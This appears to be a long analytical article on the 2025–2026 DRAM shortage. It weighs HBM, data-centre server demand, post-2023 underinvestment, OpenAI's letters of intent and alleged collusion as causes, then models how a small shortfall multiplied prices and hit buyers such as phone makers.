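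SK Hynix had finished its 2027 talks by 28 October, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Its operating margin that quarter was 80%, even with HBM at the old prices.

The new prices probably won't make HBM the more profitable product again. Conventional DRAM sold for about $1.90 a gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. At a trade ratio of three, HBM would have to sell for about $5.70 a gigabit to match its revenue per wafer, and for more to cover HBM's additional costs. The forecast average of $3.70 is well below that, as is the price of most HBM4. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, though more slowly, so the break-even price will probably rise too.

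This estimate fits Samsung's expectation that the gap in margins will narrow. In June, the Japanese bank Nomura was more optimistic and expected HBM to become as profitable as conventional DRAM in 2027, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. Conventional DRAM prices have risen further since then, but a maker with new HBM4 contracts near $5 a gigabit and a lot of DDR5 under price ceilings could still reach parity, because its average price for conventional DRAM might be well below $1.90.

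TrendForce nevertheless expects HBM to take 30% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2027. The makers appear willing to accept less revenue per wafer from HBM than from DDR5 in return for large, committed orders and a place in the next generation of accelerators. HBM buyers therefore had to offer enough to limit that gap, but they didn't have to close it.

### What the memory in one accelerator costs

An accelerator with 288 GB of HBM has 2,304 gigabits of it (288 × 8). At TrendForce's average prices, that memory costs about $3,850 in 2026 and $8,520 in 2027:

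2,304 × $1.67 ≈ $3,850

2,304 × $3.70 ≈ $8,520

The difference is nearly $4,700 per accelerator. For a rack of 72 accelerators, the cost of HBM goes from about $277,000 to $614,000. The average covers several generations of HBM, and equipping an accelerator with HBM4 would cost more. At TrendForce's price range for 2027, 288 GB of HBM4 costs between $6,900 and $12,700. The same amount of DDR5 would cost about $6,900 at September's contract price of $3 a gigabit.

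The forecast price for 2027 is $3.70 per gigabit, but some reports give it as $3.70 per gigabyte, which is too low by a factor of eight. At the mistaken price, the memory in a 288 GB accelerator would cost only $1,066. In his account of a Goldman Sachs webinar with TrendForce, 许 gives the price per gigabit in one paragraph and per gigabyte in another. 金融界's *高盛：DRAM价格或持续上涨至2028年上半年 明年HBM市场收入料增超230%* (2026) reports the same forecast per gigabit.

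The forecast for total HBM revenue confirms that the price is per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM sales to grow by over 230% in 2027 and exceed $200 billion. At $3.70 a gigabyte, $200 billion would buy 54 exabytes, slightly more than the whole DRAM industry would produce in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. At $3.70 a gigabit, it would buy a much more realistic 6.8 exabytes. The growth rate also fits, since prices 2.2 times as high and TrendForce's forecast of 50% to 60% more HBM would raise revenue by roughly 230% to 255%.

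Nvidia and other chip designers can limit the increase by using shorter stacks, but these cost more per gigabyte because each stack still needs a base die. In September, TrendForce expected eight-layer HBM to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte than twelve-layer HBM. At $3.70 a gigabit plus that surcharge, the 192 GB reported for Rubin Ultra would cost about $6,250 to $6,820. This is 20% to 27% less than the price of 288 GB without the surcharge, for a third less memory.

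## What else caused the shortage

HBM's growth in 2026 displaced about 5% of conventional DRAM output, slightly more than the 4% gap between supply and demand that GF Securities estimated. But several other changes could also have produced a gap that small. Conventional output still grew by about 22% in 2026, so if the market was balanced the year before, demand must have grown by about 27%. A few percentage points less demand or more supply would also have prevented the shortage.

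### Memory for servers

Cloud companies buy conventional DRAM as well as accelerators. In the third quarter of 2025 they began stocking up on server DDR5 and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027. TrendForce traces the widespread shortage to this change. On 29 October it raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in conventional DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, and said it would probably raise the forecast again.

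HBM alone doesn't explain the shortage's timing. TrendForce estimates that HBM demand grew faster in 2025 than in 2026, yet DDR5 was still cheap in the second quarter of 2025. HBM had probably used up much of the industry's spare capacity by then, but prices rose sharply when the server orders arrived.

In October 2025, TrendForce expected server shipments to grow only about 4% in 2026, but expected each server to contain much more memory. Micron expected data centres to receive more than twice as many DRAM bits in 2026 as in 2024, or about 41% more each year if the growth was even. With 4% more servers, the average server would need about 36% more memory, including HBM.

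A rough calculation can compare this demand with HBM's. Suppose the industry made 100 units of DRAM in 2024 and 150 in 2026, in line with Micron's growth rates. If HBM averaged 6.5% of bits in 2025 and 8.5% in 2026, it would account for roughly 3 units in 2024 and 13 in 2026. The table estimates how much more conventional DRAM data centres bought than they would have if their purchases had grown only as fast as total output. The answer depends on their share in 2024, so the table gives results for three possible values.

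| Data centres' share of all DRAM, 2024 | Their conventional DRAM, 2024 | Their conventional DRAM, 2026 | 2026 amount at the industry's growth rate | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 47 | 40 | 7 |
| 40% | 37 | 67 | 55 | 12 |
| 50% | 47 | 87 | 70 | 17 |

Over the same period, the three makers' HBM lines grew from about 270,000 wafers a month, as forecast for 2024, to between 400,000 and 500,000. The additional wafers are 6% to 10% of the industry's total and could have yielded 10 to 18 units of conventional DRAM. The two effects are therefore similar in size. The server figures may be too low, because Micron expected purchases to more than double, but they also include servers unrelated to AI.

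Nvidia's racks add to the demand for LPDDR. A GB200 rack has up to 17 TB of LPDDR5X and about 13.8 TB of HBM, which takes as many wafers to make as 41 TB of conventional DRAM. The LPDDR5X accounts for nearly 30% of the silicon in the rack's memory. In a Vera Rubin rack, it accounts for up to 47%, or about 30% if Nvidia halves the amount of LPDDR5X as planned.

All this is an effect of AI, but not of the extra silicon HBM needs per gigabyte. If a gigabyte of HBM took no more wafer area than a gigabyte of DDR5, HBM would displace only a third as much conventional memory, but cloud companies would still want just as much DDR5. Shorter HBM stacks wouldn't reduce their orders either. Laptop makers compete with HBM for unprocessed wafers and with servers for finished DDR5 dies. Memory makers can redirect finished dies much faster than they can convert a production line.

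The two kinds of demand are connected, however, because every accelerator with HBM needs a server that also uses conventional DRAM. Cloud companies expect to need a lot of conventional DRAM for years. Bloomingbit's *AI Giants Seek Five-Year DRAM Deals With Samsung, SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix was preparing long-term DRAM agreements with companies including Microsoft and Google.

### Slow growth after the 2023 glut

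Factories take years to build, so a company that wanted a new one to produce memory in 2026 had to commit to it around 2022 or 2023, when memory makers were cutting both production and investment. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed on 7 April 2023, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). SK Hynix also said in October 2022 that it would reduce its 2023 investment by more than half, and Micron planned a cut of about 30%.

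The production cuts probably had little direct effect on output in 2026, because a maker can restart idle machines. The investment cuts had a longer-lasting effect, because makers still had to build the factories they had put off.

Missed investment also matters more than it did in earlier decades. When DRAM density grew a hundredfold in ten years, or about 58% a year, makers could meet a lot of new demand with existing factories. Now that density only doubles in ten years, or grows about 7% a year, a maker needs about 12% more wafers to increase output by 20%, unless it can move old lines to a much newer node.

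It is hard to measure how much the makers' caution reduced supply, because that depends on what they would otherwise have built. If caution reduced the industry's growth by only 2 percentage points a year from 2024 to 2026, output in 2026 would have been about 5% lower. That is about as much as conventional DRAM lost to HBM's growth that year. HBM also caused part of the slow growth, because it took investment as well as wafers.

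Large makers normally sell older equipment to smaller companies, which use it to produce cheap memory. Korean companies instead stored working machines because they feared US retaliation if the machines reached buyers with links to China, according to Burch (2026) in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, an analysis from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. Burch gives no figure for the lost output.

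Between April and June 2025, the big three also announced that they would wind down mainstream production of DDR4. LPDDR4, the older memory for phones and small devices, was being phased out too. This was a serious problem for companies that make televisions or network equipment, because a circuit board designed for DDR4 can't simply take DDR5.

Retiring DDR4 doesn't necessarily reduce the total supply of DRAM. A production line that moves to a newer node eventually produces more memory. If the maker uses the line for HBM, the lost output is already counted as part of HBM's effect. The retirement therefore explains the shortage of DDR4 better than the shortage of DRAM as a whole.

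### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its data centre project. Each company signed a letter of intent. News reports soon settled on a figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or 40% of world output.

The companies described the figure of 900,000 wafers differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to increase production of advanced memory, "targeting" that number of wafer starts. SK Group (2025) described it as the upper limit of OpenAI's demand for HBM and said further talks would determine the actual volumes. Samsung (2025) called it a projection of OpenAI's memory demand and said it would "contribute" towards it.

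None of these statements mentions a firm order. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, the letters didn't oblige OpenAI to buy any chips or the makers to deliver any. Nearly a year later, TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) still described the memory agreement with Samsung as a letter of intent. By then, though, Samsung was reportedly supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip.

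The 40% comes from dividing 900,000 wafers by 2.25 million, TechInsights' estimate of the world's monthly DRAM wafer production in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift*. But South Korea's top presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, said OpenAI wanted to order the 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to The Express Tribune (2025). The percentage therefore compares projected demand in 2029 with output in 2025. If world capacity grew by 5% a year, 900,000 wafers would be 33% of it in 2029, or 27% if it grew by 10% a year.

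Samsung and SK Hynix could not have supplied OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month in 2025 or 2026. DIGITIMES puts Samsung's capacity at the time at 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at about 500,000, so OpenAI would have taken roughly 80% of their combined capacity. SK Group said the target was more than double the industry's HBM capacity. Meeting it depended on factories and equipment that the two companies had yet to add.

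The announcement may still have affected prices. Burch writes that it pushed them up further, and buyers who believed that 40% of supply was gone had good reason to order early. But it came after the cloud companies' third-quarter orders, so it can't have started the shortage. OpenAI's demand also overlaps with that for HBM and server memory, because much of the memory it uses arrives inside accelerators and servers that other companies sell. Adding the 900,000 wafers to those figures would count some memory twice.

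Burch suggests that OpenAI may have bought excess memory to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. He compares the 10.8 million wafers a year that OpenAI would receive with the 3 million that a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need. The first figure treats the letters of intent as contracts and assumes that OpenAI would receive the full amount every month. The second is unclear, because Burch estimates that Stargate needs 3 million Nvidia boards at half a wafer each, which comes to 1.5 million wafers, not 3 million. There is no direct evidence of the motive, and a large letter of intent is easier to explain as an attempt to secure future supply.

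### Did the makers hold back supply?

On 25 June 2026, a group of American consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of colluding since 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, and of driving its price up by about 700%. Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on 14 November. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they make an illegal agreement plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish that the companies colluded.

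Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026). Micron avoided charges by cooperating with investigators. In a related suit, 34 American states alleged that industry leaders had agreed to cut production to raise prices, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). Caixin's *存储三巨头三星、SK海力士、美光遭反垄断诉讼 美法院驳回撤诉申请* (2026) reports that the court took this history into account in its November ruling.

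No later accusation has been proven. In 2018, Chinese regulators questioned Micron and SK Hynix about rising memory prices, but TrendForce saw no sign of an anti-monopoly case at the time, according to Caixin Global's *Chipmakers Micron, Hynix Confirm Probe by Chinese Regulator* (2018). American buyers also sued, alleging that memory makers restricted supply between 2016 and 2018. A court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The makers called the 2026 suit a "repackaged version" of that one, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

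American law allows competitors to make similar decisions independently, even if each expects the others to do the same, but forbids them to agree on those decisions. The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement, so they rely on actions they think the companies would not have taken without one. The table gives the judge's views as LitNews reports them, next to explanations that don't require an agreement.

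| Alleged action | Judge's view | Possible explanation without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production cuts in 2022 and 2023 | Parallel, despite Samsung's delay of over four months | A glut of unsold memory |
| Shift to HBM | Not enough by itself | HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
| Winding down DDR4 within one quarter | Supports the claim | Chinese competition and better returns on newer products |
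| Closing Crucial, Micron's consumer brand | Supports the claim | Micron wanted the memory for larger customers |
| Delaying or halting new factories | Supports the claim | Fear of another glut |
| Asking customers nearly identical questions | Strongly supports the claim | Each maker wanted to prevent hoarding |

The most suspicious item is that all three companies allegedly began vetting customers with almost the same questionnaire in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* reports that the makers were individually asking buyers to disclose their own customers and order volumes. Companies with the same problem may ask similar questions, but nearly identical wording is harder to explain by chance. Even if the makers did coordinate the questions, they did so months after the shortage began, so the coordination would be evidence of contact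 between them, not of what caused the shortage.

Micron's decision to close Crucial is weaker evidence. The company announced it in December 2025, when memory was extremely profitable, but could use the same dies in server modules. The closure took memory away from people who build or upgrade their own PCs, but it didn't necessarily reduce the total supply.

The plaintiffs also claim that the makers "each cut conventional DRAM supply further" as prices rose (quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices*, 2026). But industry figures suggest that conventional output probably grew by about 17% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, and CXMT is too small to account for all of that growth. The makers could still have agreed to increase output more slowly than they would have in open competition, but that is a different claim, and proving it would require an estimate of how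 much each would have produced without an agreement.

In a competitive market, the plaintiffs argue, at least one company would have raised output to win sales from the others (TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026)). But a large maker that expands also lowers the price of everything else it sells. Suppose a company adds enough memory to raise world output by 1%. If *s* is its share of the market in percent, its revenue stays the same when the price falls by this fraction:

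break-even price fall = 1 ÷ (*s* + 1)

The table uses each maker's share of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and leaves out the cost of making the extra memory.

| Who expands | Market share | Price fall that cancels the extra revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | 2.6% |
| SK Hynix | 28.7% | 3.4% |
| Micron | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| All three, acting as one company | 87.1% | 1.1% |

If 1% more memory lowered the price by 2%, each maker would gain revenue by expanding alone, so the makers would need an agreement to hold back. If it lowered the price by more than 4.6%, no maker would gain revenue by expanding, so they would have reason to hold back even without an agreement. The second case seems closer to the market of 2026. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for server DRAM would rise by about 270% that year, during a shortage that GF Securities put at 4%. Even if the true shortage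 were five times as large, 1% more memory would have lowered prices by about 6%.

This calculation applies to the short run. Over several years, buyers can find ways to use less memory and competitors can take the customers that a cautious maker turns away. Expansion then becomes more attractive, but a new factory may open just as prices collapse, as many did in the 1990s. Each maker therefore had its own reasons to build slowly after 2023, and high barriers to entry gave it time to do so. According to the complaint quoted in PC Gamer's *Memory crisis heads to court*, a new competitor would need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier and decades of manufacturing knowledge, while US export controls keep Chinese makers from getting current equipment.

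The companies have since increased their investment. In March 2026, Samsung planned to spend more than 110 trillion won ($73.3 billion) on chip capacity and research that year, 22% more than in 2025 (Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026)). Four days after the plaintiffs filed their suit, Samsung and SK Hynix announced 800 trillion won ($518 billion) of new plants (PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026)). These plans are hard to reconcile with an agreement to keep supply low indefinitely. They are weaker evidence about whether the companies restricted supply from 2023 to 2025, because companies that had done so might still build plants once prices soared.

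### Ranking the causes

Data centres' demand for conventional DRAM probably contributed most to the shortage, slightly more than HBM did. Over two years, each took roughly the same amount of memory from other buyers, but the jump in DDR5 orders came just before prices rose sharply. Together they took between 17 and 35 of the 150 units the industry made in 2026, several times the estimated gap of 4%, or 6 units. Without AI, however, a surplus of that size wouldn't have lasted long, because the makers would have built less or cut production again.

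Low investment after the 2023 glut ranks third among the causes, though the size of its effect is the most uncertain. It may have reduced the memory supply in 2026 by as much as HBM's growth did. But memory makers had planned for ordinary growth in demand, and their plans might have been adequate if AI companies had not bought so much more than expected. The retirement of DDR4 hit buyers who depended on it hard but had much less effect on the overall shortage. OpenAI's letters of intent probably affected expectations more than the supply of memory in 2026.

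Collusion can't yet be ranked against the other causes. The known facts fit independent caution by the memory makers at least as well as a secret agreement. An agreement would also overlap with low investment and the retirement of DDR4, because the makers allegedly restricted supply through both.

Better data could change this ranking of causes. Monthly figures since 2022 for each maker's wafer starts and working bits, broken down by product, would show how far HBM displaced conventional DRAM. Sales figures that separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and memory in use from memory in storage, would show how much data centres contributed to the shortage. The makers' internal investment plans would show which factories they postponed and why. The lawsuit could reveal some of those plans. The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December 2026, and the judge has scheduled the first case management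 conference for 12 January 2027.

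## How the shortfall raised prices and who went without

### How a gap of 4% can multiply prices

In February 2026, GF Securities put the gap between DRAM supply and demand at 4%. By the third quarter, contract prices for conventional DRAM were about five times as high as a year earlier. A small shortage can raise prices this much when buyers find it hard to use less, because the price has to keep rising until enough of them cut their purchases.

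Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity *e* is the same at every price. Buyers who would take a quantity *Q* at the old price then take *Q* × *p*^(−*e*) when the price is *p* times as high. If supply falls short of *Q* by a fraction *s*, the price has to rise until buyers want only (1 − *s*) × *Q*. Solving for *p* gives:

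price factor = (1 − *s*)^(−1/*e*)

| Shortfall | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

The elasticities in the table are illustrative, not measured. With an elasticity of 1, a 5% shortfall raises the price by about 5%. With an elasticity of 0.1, it raises the price by two thirds, and with 0.05, the price almost triples.

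Demand for memory probably falls only a little in the short run when its price rises. A phone or laptop won't start without DRAM, and no other part can do its job. Manufacturers also settle a product's design months before they build it, so they can't quickly switch to another type of memory or make the software need less.

Memory was also a small part of the cost of most products. Suppose it makes up 10% of the cost of a phone, the maker passes all its costs on to customers, and phone sales fall by 1% for every 1% increase in price. If memory gets 10% more expensive, the phone's price rises by 1% and sales fall by 1%. The maker then buys 1% less memory, so its elasticity of demand for memory is only 0.1. If memory's price rises until it makes up 30% of the cost, the elasticity is 0.3. Buyers of memory therefore become more sensitive to its price as it climbs, which the constant-elasticity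 formula leaves out.

Even a low elasticity doesn't fully explain a fivefold price rise. For prices to rise that much, a 5% shortfall would require an elasticity of about 0.03, while an elasticity of 0.1 would require a shortfall of about 15%. Orders to rebuild low inventories, which the 4% figure leaves out, could easily have made the shortfall that large.

### Empty stockrooms and panic orders

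DRAM makers held 13 to 17 weeks' worth of finished memory at the end of 2024. This fell to 3 to 8 weeks' worth in July 2025 and 2 to 4 in October, according to TrendForce figures in Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*.

A 4% gap is about two weeks of supply a year (0.04 × 52), so makers with 13 weeks in storage could have covered it for six years. By October 2025 they had two to four weeks left, probably little more than they needed to keep deliveries running. Some of the memory customers received in 2025 came from storage, and that extra supply ran out just as cloud companies placed large orders for server DDR5. In November, TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) described suppliers' stocks as almost depleted and expected shipments to grow much more slowly.

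Customers responded by trying to stockpile memory. A company that wants to add two weeks' supply within a quarter has to order about 15% more than it uses in that quarter (2 ÷ 13 weeks). If every buyer did this at once, the extra orders would be almost four times as large as the 4% gap. These orders are temporary, but they raise the price for everyone while they last.

The largest buyers tried to secure memory early. In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron they would take as much memory as it could deliver at any price, two people briefed on the talks told Reuters. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix to ask for supplies.

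Small traders also hoarded memory, including one in Beijing who had stockpiled 20,000 units of DDR4 in the hope of higher prices. Distributors' price quotes in Shenzhen had been valid for a month, but now expired within a day and sometimes within an hour. From 1 November, the Tokyo computer shop Ark limited each customer to a total of eight drives and memory products. The price of 32 GB of DDR5 in Tokyo rose from about 17,000 yen in mid-October to more than 47,000 yen within weeks.

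Kelt Reeves, who runs the custom PC maker Falcon Northwest, told Mochizuki that Micron's December decision to close Crucial started another "stampede" for the remaining stock and drove prices to new highs in January. Sellers also had reason to hold memory back. Suh Young-hwan, who owns three PC shops in Seoul, said it was wiser not to do business that day because prices would almost certainly be higher the next.

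At the end of December 2025, cloud companies and the top PC and phone brands had steady supplies, while companies that assemble memory modules or sell servers to businesses were severely short, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). The imbalance continued into 2026. In the second quarter, a shortage of server processors slowed the assembly of new servers, so memory piled up at the American cloud companies. They kept buying because memory makers' first plans for 2027 included too little server memory, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Some of the DRAM that other buyers could not get was therefore sitting unused in storage.

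Price rises reached buyers faster after Samsung switched from yearly to roughly quarterly contract reviews. A laptop maker that had just signed a contract was safe from higher prices for about three months instead of up to a year. In June, IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) called short contracts and spot buying "increasingly unworkable" and found buyers turning to longer agreements. These agreements help the buyers who get them, but memory makers that can't raise prices for those buyers have more reason to raise them for everyone else. TrendForce expected the increases from the third quarter onward to come mainly from buyers without an agreement and from sales beyond the agreed volumes.

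### Contract prices quarter by quarter

TrendForce forecasts contract prices for each quarter and reports actual prices for some. The table shows the change in conventional DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter, alongside revenue for the whole DRAM industry, including HBM. Industry revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, before prices rose steeply.

| Quarter | Forecast | Result or later estimate | DRAM revenue |
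|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, later 18–23% | 45–50% (result) | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, later 90–95% | 93–98% (result) | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% (estimate) | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | – |

Even TrendForce, which tracks memory prices, repeatedly underestimated the increases. At the end of October 2025, a third of the way through the fourth quarter, it expected prices to rise 18–23% that quarter, but they rose more than twice that much. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) then raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026. Its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reported a result slightly above even the revised range.

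The table's second-quarter figure is only a forecast, but revenue figures support it. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reports that bit shipments grew only modestly that quarter, so most of the 59.5% revenue increase must have come from higher prices. The third-quarter figure is an estimate from early October, published in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

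The two results alone mean that prices almost tripled in six months (1.45 × 1.93 = 2.8 at the low end). Adding the forecast for the second quarter and the estimate for the third puts prices in the third quarter of 2026 at 5.0 to 5.7 times their level a year earlier. The price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose by about as much, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 (5.5 times), according to figures in TechRadar.

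Prices kept rising after that. 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) puts the price of the DDR5 chip at about $52 in October, the tenth monthly record in a row. (The article lists the chip as 16 gigabytes, but at that price it must be 16 gigabits.) The article also reports that contract prices for October to December were more than 10% higher than in the previous quarter, in line with TrendForce's forecast.

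The older DDR4 has become more expensive per gigabit than DDR5. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $27.50 in October, up from $26 in September, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026). The same chip cost $2.90 when tracking of its price began in June 2016. The October price works out to $3.44 a gigabit, compared with $3.25 for DDR5. The large makers are retiring DDR4, but many products still need it.

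Percentage increases became much smaller in the second half of 2026, but dollar increases did not. If the price in the third quarter of 2025 was 100, the 45–50% rise in the next quarter added 45 to 50. A year later the price was between 500 and 570, so a 10–15% rise adds 50 to 86.

Evertiq attributes the slowdown to price ceilings on almost half of all purchases and to PC and phone makers nearing the most they could pay. If prices rise by 12% on average and the ceilings limit increases on half of the volume to 5%, prices for the other half have to rise by 19%. But buyers without ceilings had begun to resist. 财联社 reports that some memory makers asked PC companies for 15–20% more in the talks for the fourth quarter, and large deals stalled. TrendForce still expected PC memory prices to rise by 13–18%, because PC makers had no other source.

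Spot prices didn't always move with contract prices. DDR5 had recently become cheaper in the United States and China when TrendForce forecast the 58–63% rise in contract prices for the second quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*. In July, contract increases were slowing, but spot prices for DDR5 modules reached record highs, according to *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (Han, 2026). A drop in spot prices is weak evidence that a shortage is ending, because the spot market is small and many of its customers, such as people upgrading gaming PCs, can wait a few months, which a company with a production line to supply usually can't do.

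### Five times the revenue from little more memory

The DRAM industry's growth came mostly from higher prices, according to Counterpoint's figures. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments in bits rose only about 4%. The 4% is probably the increase from the second quarter, since TechRadar describes it as the rise "in the quarter". A 4% rise over a full year would be hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast of more than 20% for 2026.

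The average price rose steeply under either reading. If shipments rose 4% over the year, it was 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). If they rose 23%, it was 3.8 times as high. Both increases are smaller than the fivefold rise in contract prices for conventional DRAM, as expected, because the average includes HBM, whose prices had barely changed by then.

MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, said in October that DRAM had once sold for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit and now cost about $2. The 2026 average for all DRAM was nearly double the 2018 peak of about $1 a gigabit for memory in server modules, one of the more expensive kinds.

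### Cloud companies came first

During the shortage, memory makers could sell each chip to the highest bidder, usually a cloud company. TrendForce reported in November 2025 and again in June 2026 that cloud companies accepted higher prices, which forced every other customer to pay more to keep its share. A phone company was therefore bidding against buyers with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, even if it never dealt with them.

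TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs will take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. The remaining 49% must cover all other uses, including the LPDDR5X in Nvidia's racks. Servers also received most of the additional supply in the second quarter.

TrendForce estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expects them to rise another 270% in 2026. A server's DRAM would then cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in the middle of 2025 (1.64 × 3.7).

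Of every $100 that the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. Suppose memory costs three times as much on average as it did at the end of 2025, which is about what contract prices for conventional DRAM suggest. At the old prices, the same memory would have cost less than $16, and the total would have been about $69. Memory's share would have been 23%, and capital spending would have grown by a little over a third in 2026 instead of the 98% that TrendForce forecasts. Higher prices probably added less than this to spending, since some of the companies have price ceilings.

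Cloud companies were less sensitive to the price of memory than one would expect of buyers that spend almost half their budget on it. Without memory, their servers would earn nothing, and neither would the accelerators, buildings and power connections they had already paid for. They were also racing one another to add capacity. But even they have slowly begun to respond to the price. According to TrendForce, cloud companies and server makers have been replacing some of their 96 GB and 128 GB modules with 32 GB and 64 GB ones since the first half of 2026, partly to save money and partly because they lacked processors.

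Sellers of ordinary servers and network equipment were in a weaker position. In February 2026, the network equipment maker Cisco blamed the memory shortage for a poor profit forecast, and its shares had their worst fall in nearly four years. Steinar Sonsteby, chief executive of the Norwegian IT firm Atea, told analysts that month that his company was dealing with the situation "hour by hour and day by day".

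Samsung was both a seller and a buyer of memory during the shortage. It reported a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, but its mobile and network division, which has to buy memory for its Galaxy phones, made an operating loss.

### Phones

Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar's report on the third quarter of 2026. That matches the largest cut phone makers were considering in February, when Chinese media reported that Oppo would lower its annual shipment target by up to 20%.

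The shortage affected cheap phones most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. In February 2026, Counterpoint estimated that DRAM could soon account for as much as 30% of the parts cost of a low-end phone, up from 10% in early 2025. For the share to triple, the price of memory has to rise almost fourfold, because the total cost rises with it. The table compares a cheap phone with an expensive one at the same price per gigabyte. The costs are invented, but the cheap phone's memory shares match Counterpoint's two percentages.

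| | Cheap phone, 4 GB | Expensive phone, 12 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Parts cost before | $100 | $500 |
| Memory before | $10 | $30 |
| Memory after | $39 | $116 |
| Parts cost after | $129 | $586 |
| Increase in parts cost | 29% | 17% |
| Memory's share after | 30% | 20% |

Memory for the expensive phone costs $86 more, but its maker usually has a larger profit margin to absorb some of the increase, and its customers are less likely to be put off by a higher price. The maker of the cheap phone has to cover an extra $29 on a product that people buy because it is cheap. If the price of memory rises fivefold, as conventional contract prices did, the cheap phone costs 40% more to make, and memory accounts for 36% of the cost of its parts.

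Phone memory kept getting more expensive after Counterpoint's estimate. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated rises of at least 70–75% for LPDDR4X, the older kind, and 78–83% for LPDDR5X in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung raised its prices in one large step, while SK Hynix's first offers suggested a more gradual increase.

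Makers of expensive phones could also save money by including less memory. TrendForce found that 12 GB was becoming standard in high-end phones, with fewer models offering 16 GB, while mid-range phones were going back to 8 GB. A high-end phone with 12 GB uses a quarter less memory than one with 16 GB and still works well. But entry-level phones mostly had 4 GB already, and few current apps would run well on less. Francis Wong, marketing chief of the phone maker Realme in India, told Reuters in late 2025 that manufacturers might save on cameras, processors or batteries, but would have to absorb the cost of memory and storage in full. He thought Realme's prices might have to rise by 20% to 30% by June 2026.

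Despite these cuts, TrendForce expected the average phone to have 8.5 GB of memory in 2026, 10% more than the year before. The average can rise because companies sell fewer cheap phones. A company that sells 50 phones with 4 GB and 50 with 12 GB has an average of 8 GB. If it cuts the 4 GB phones to 30, the average rises to 9 GB, even though no customer gets more memory.

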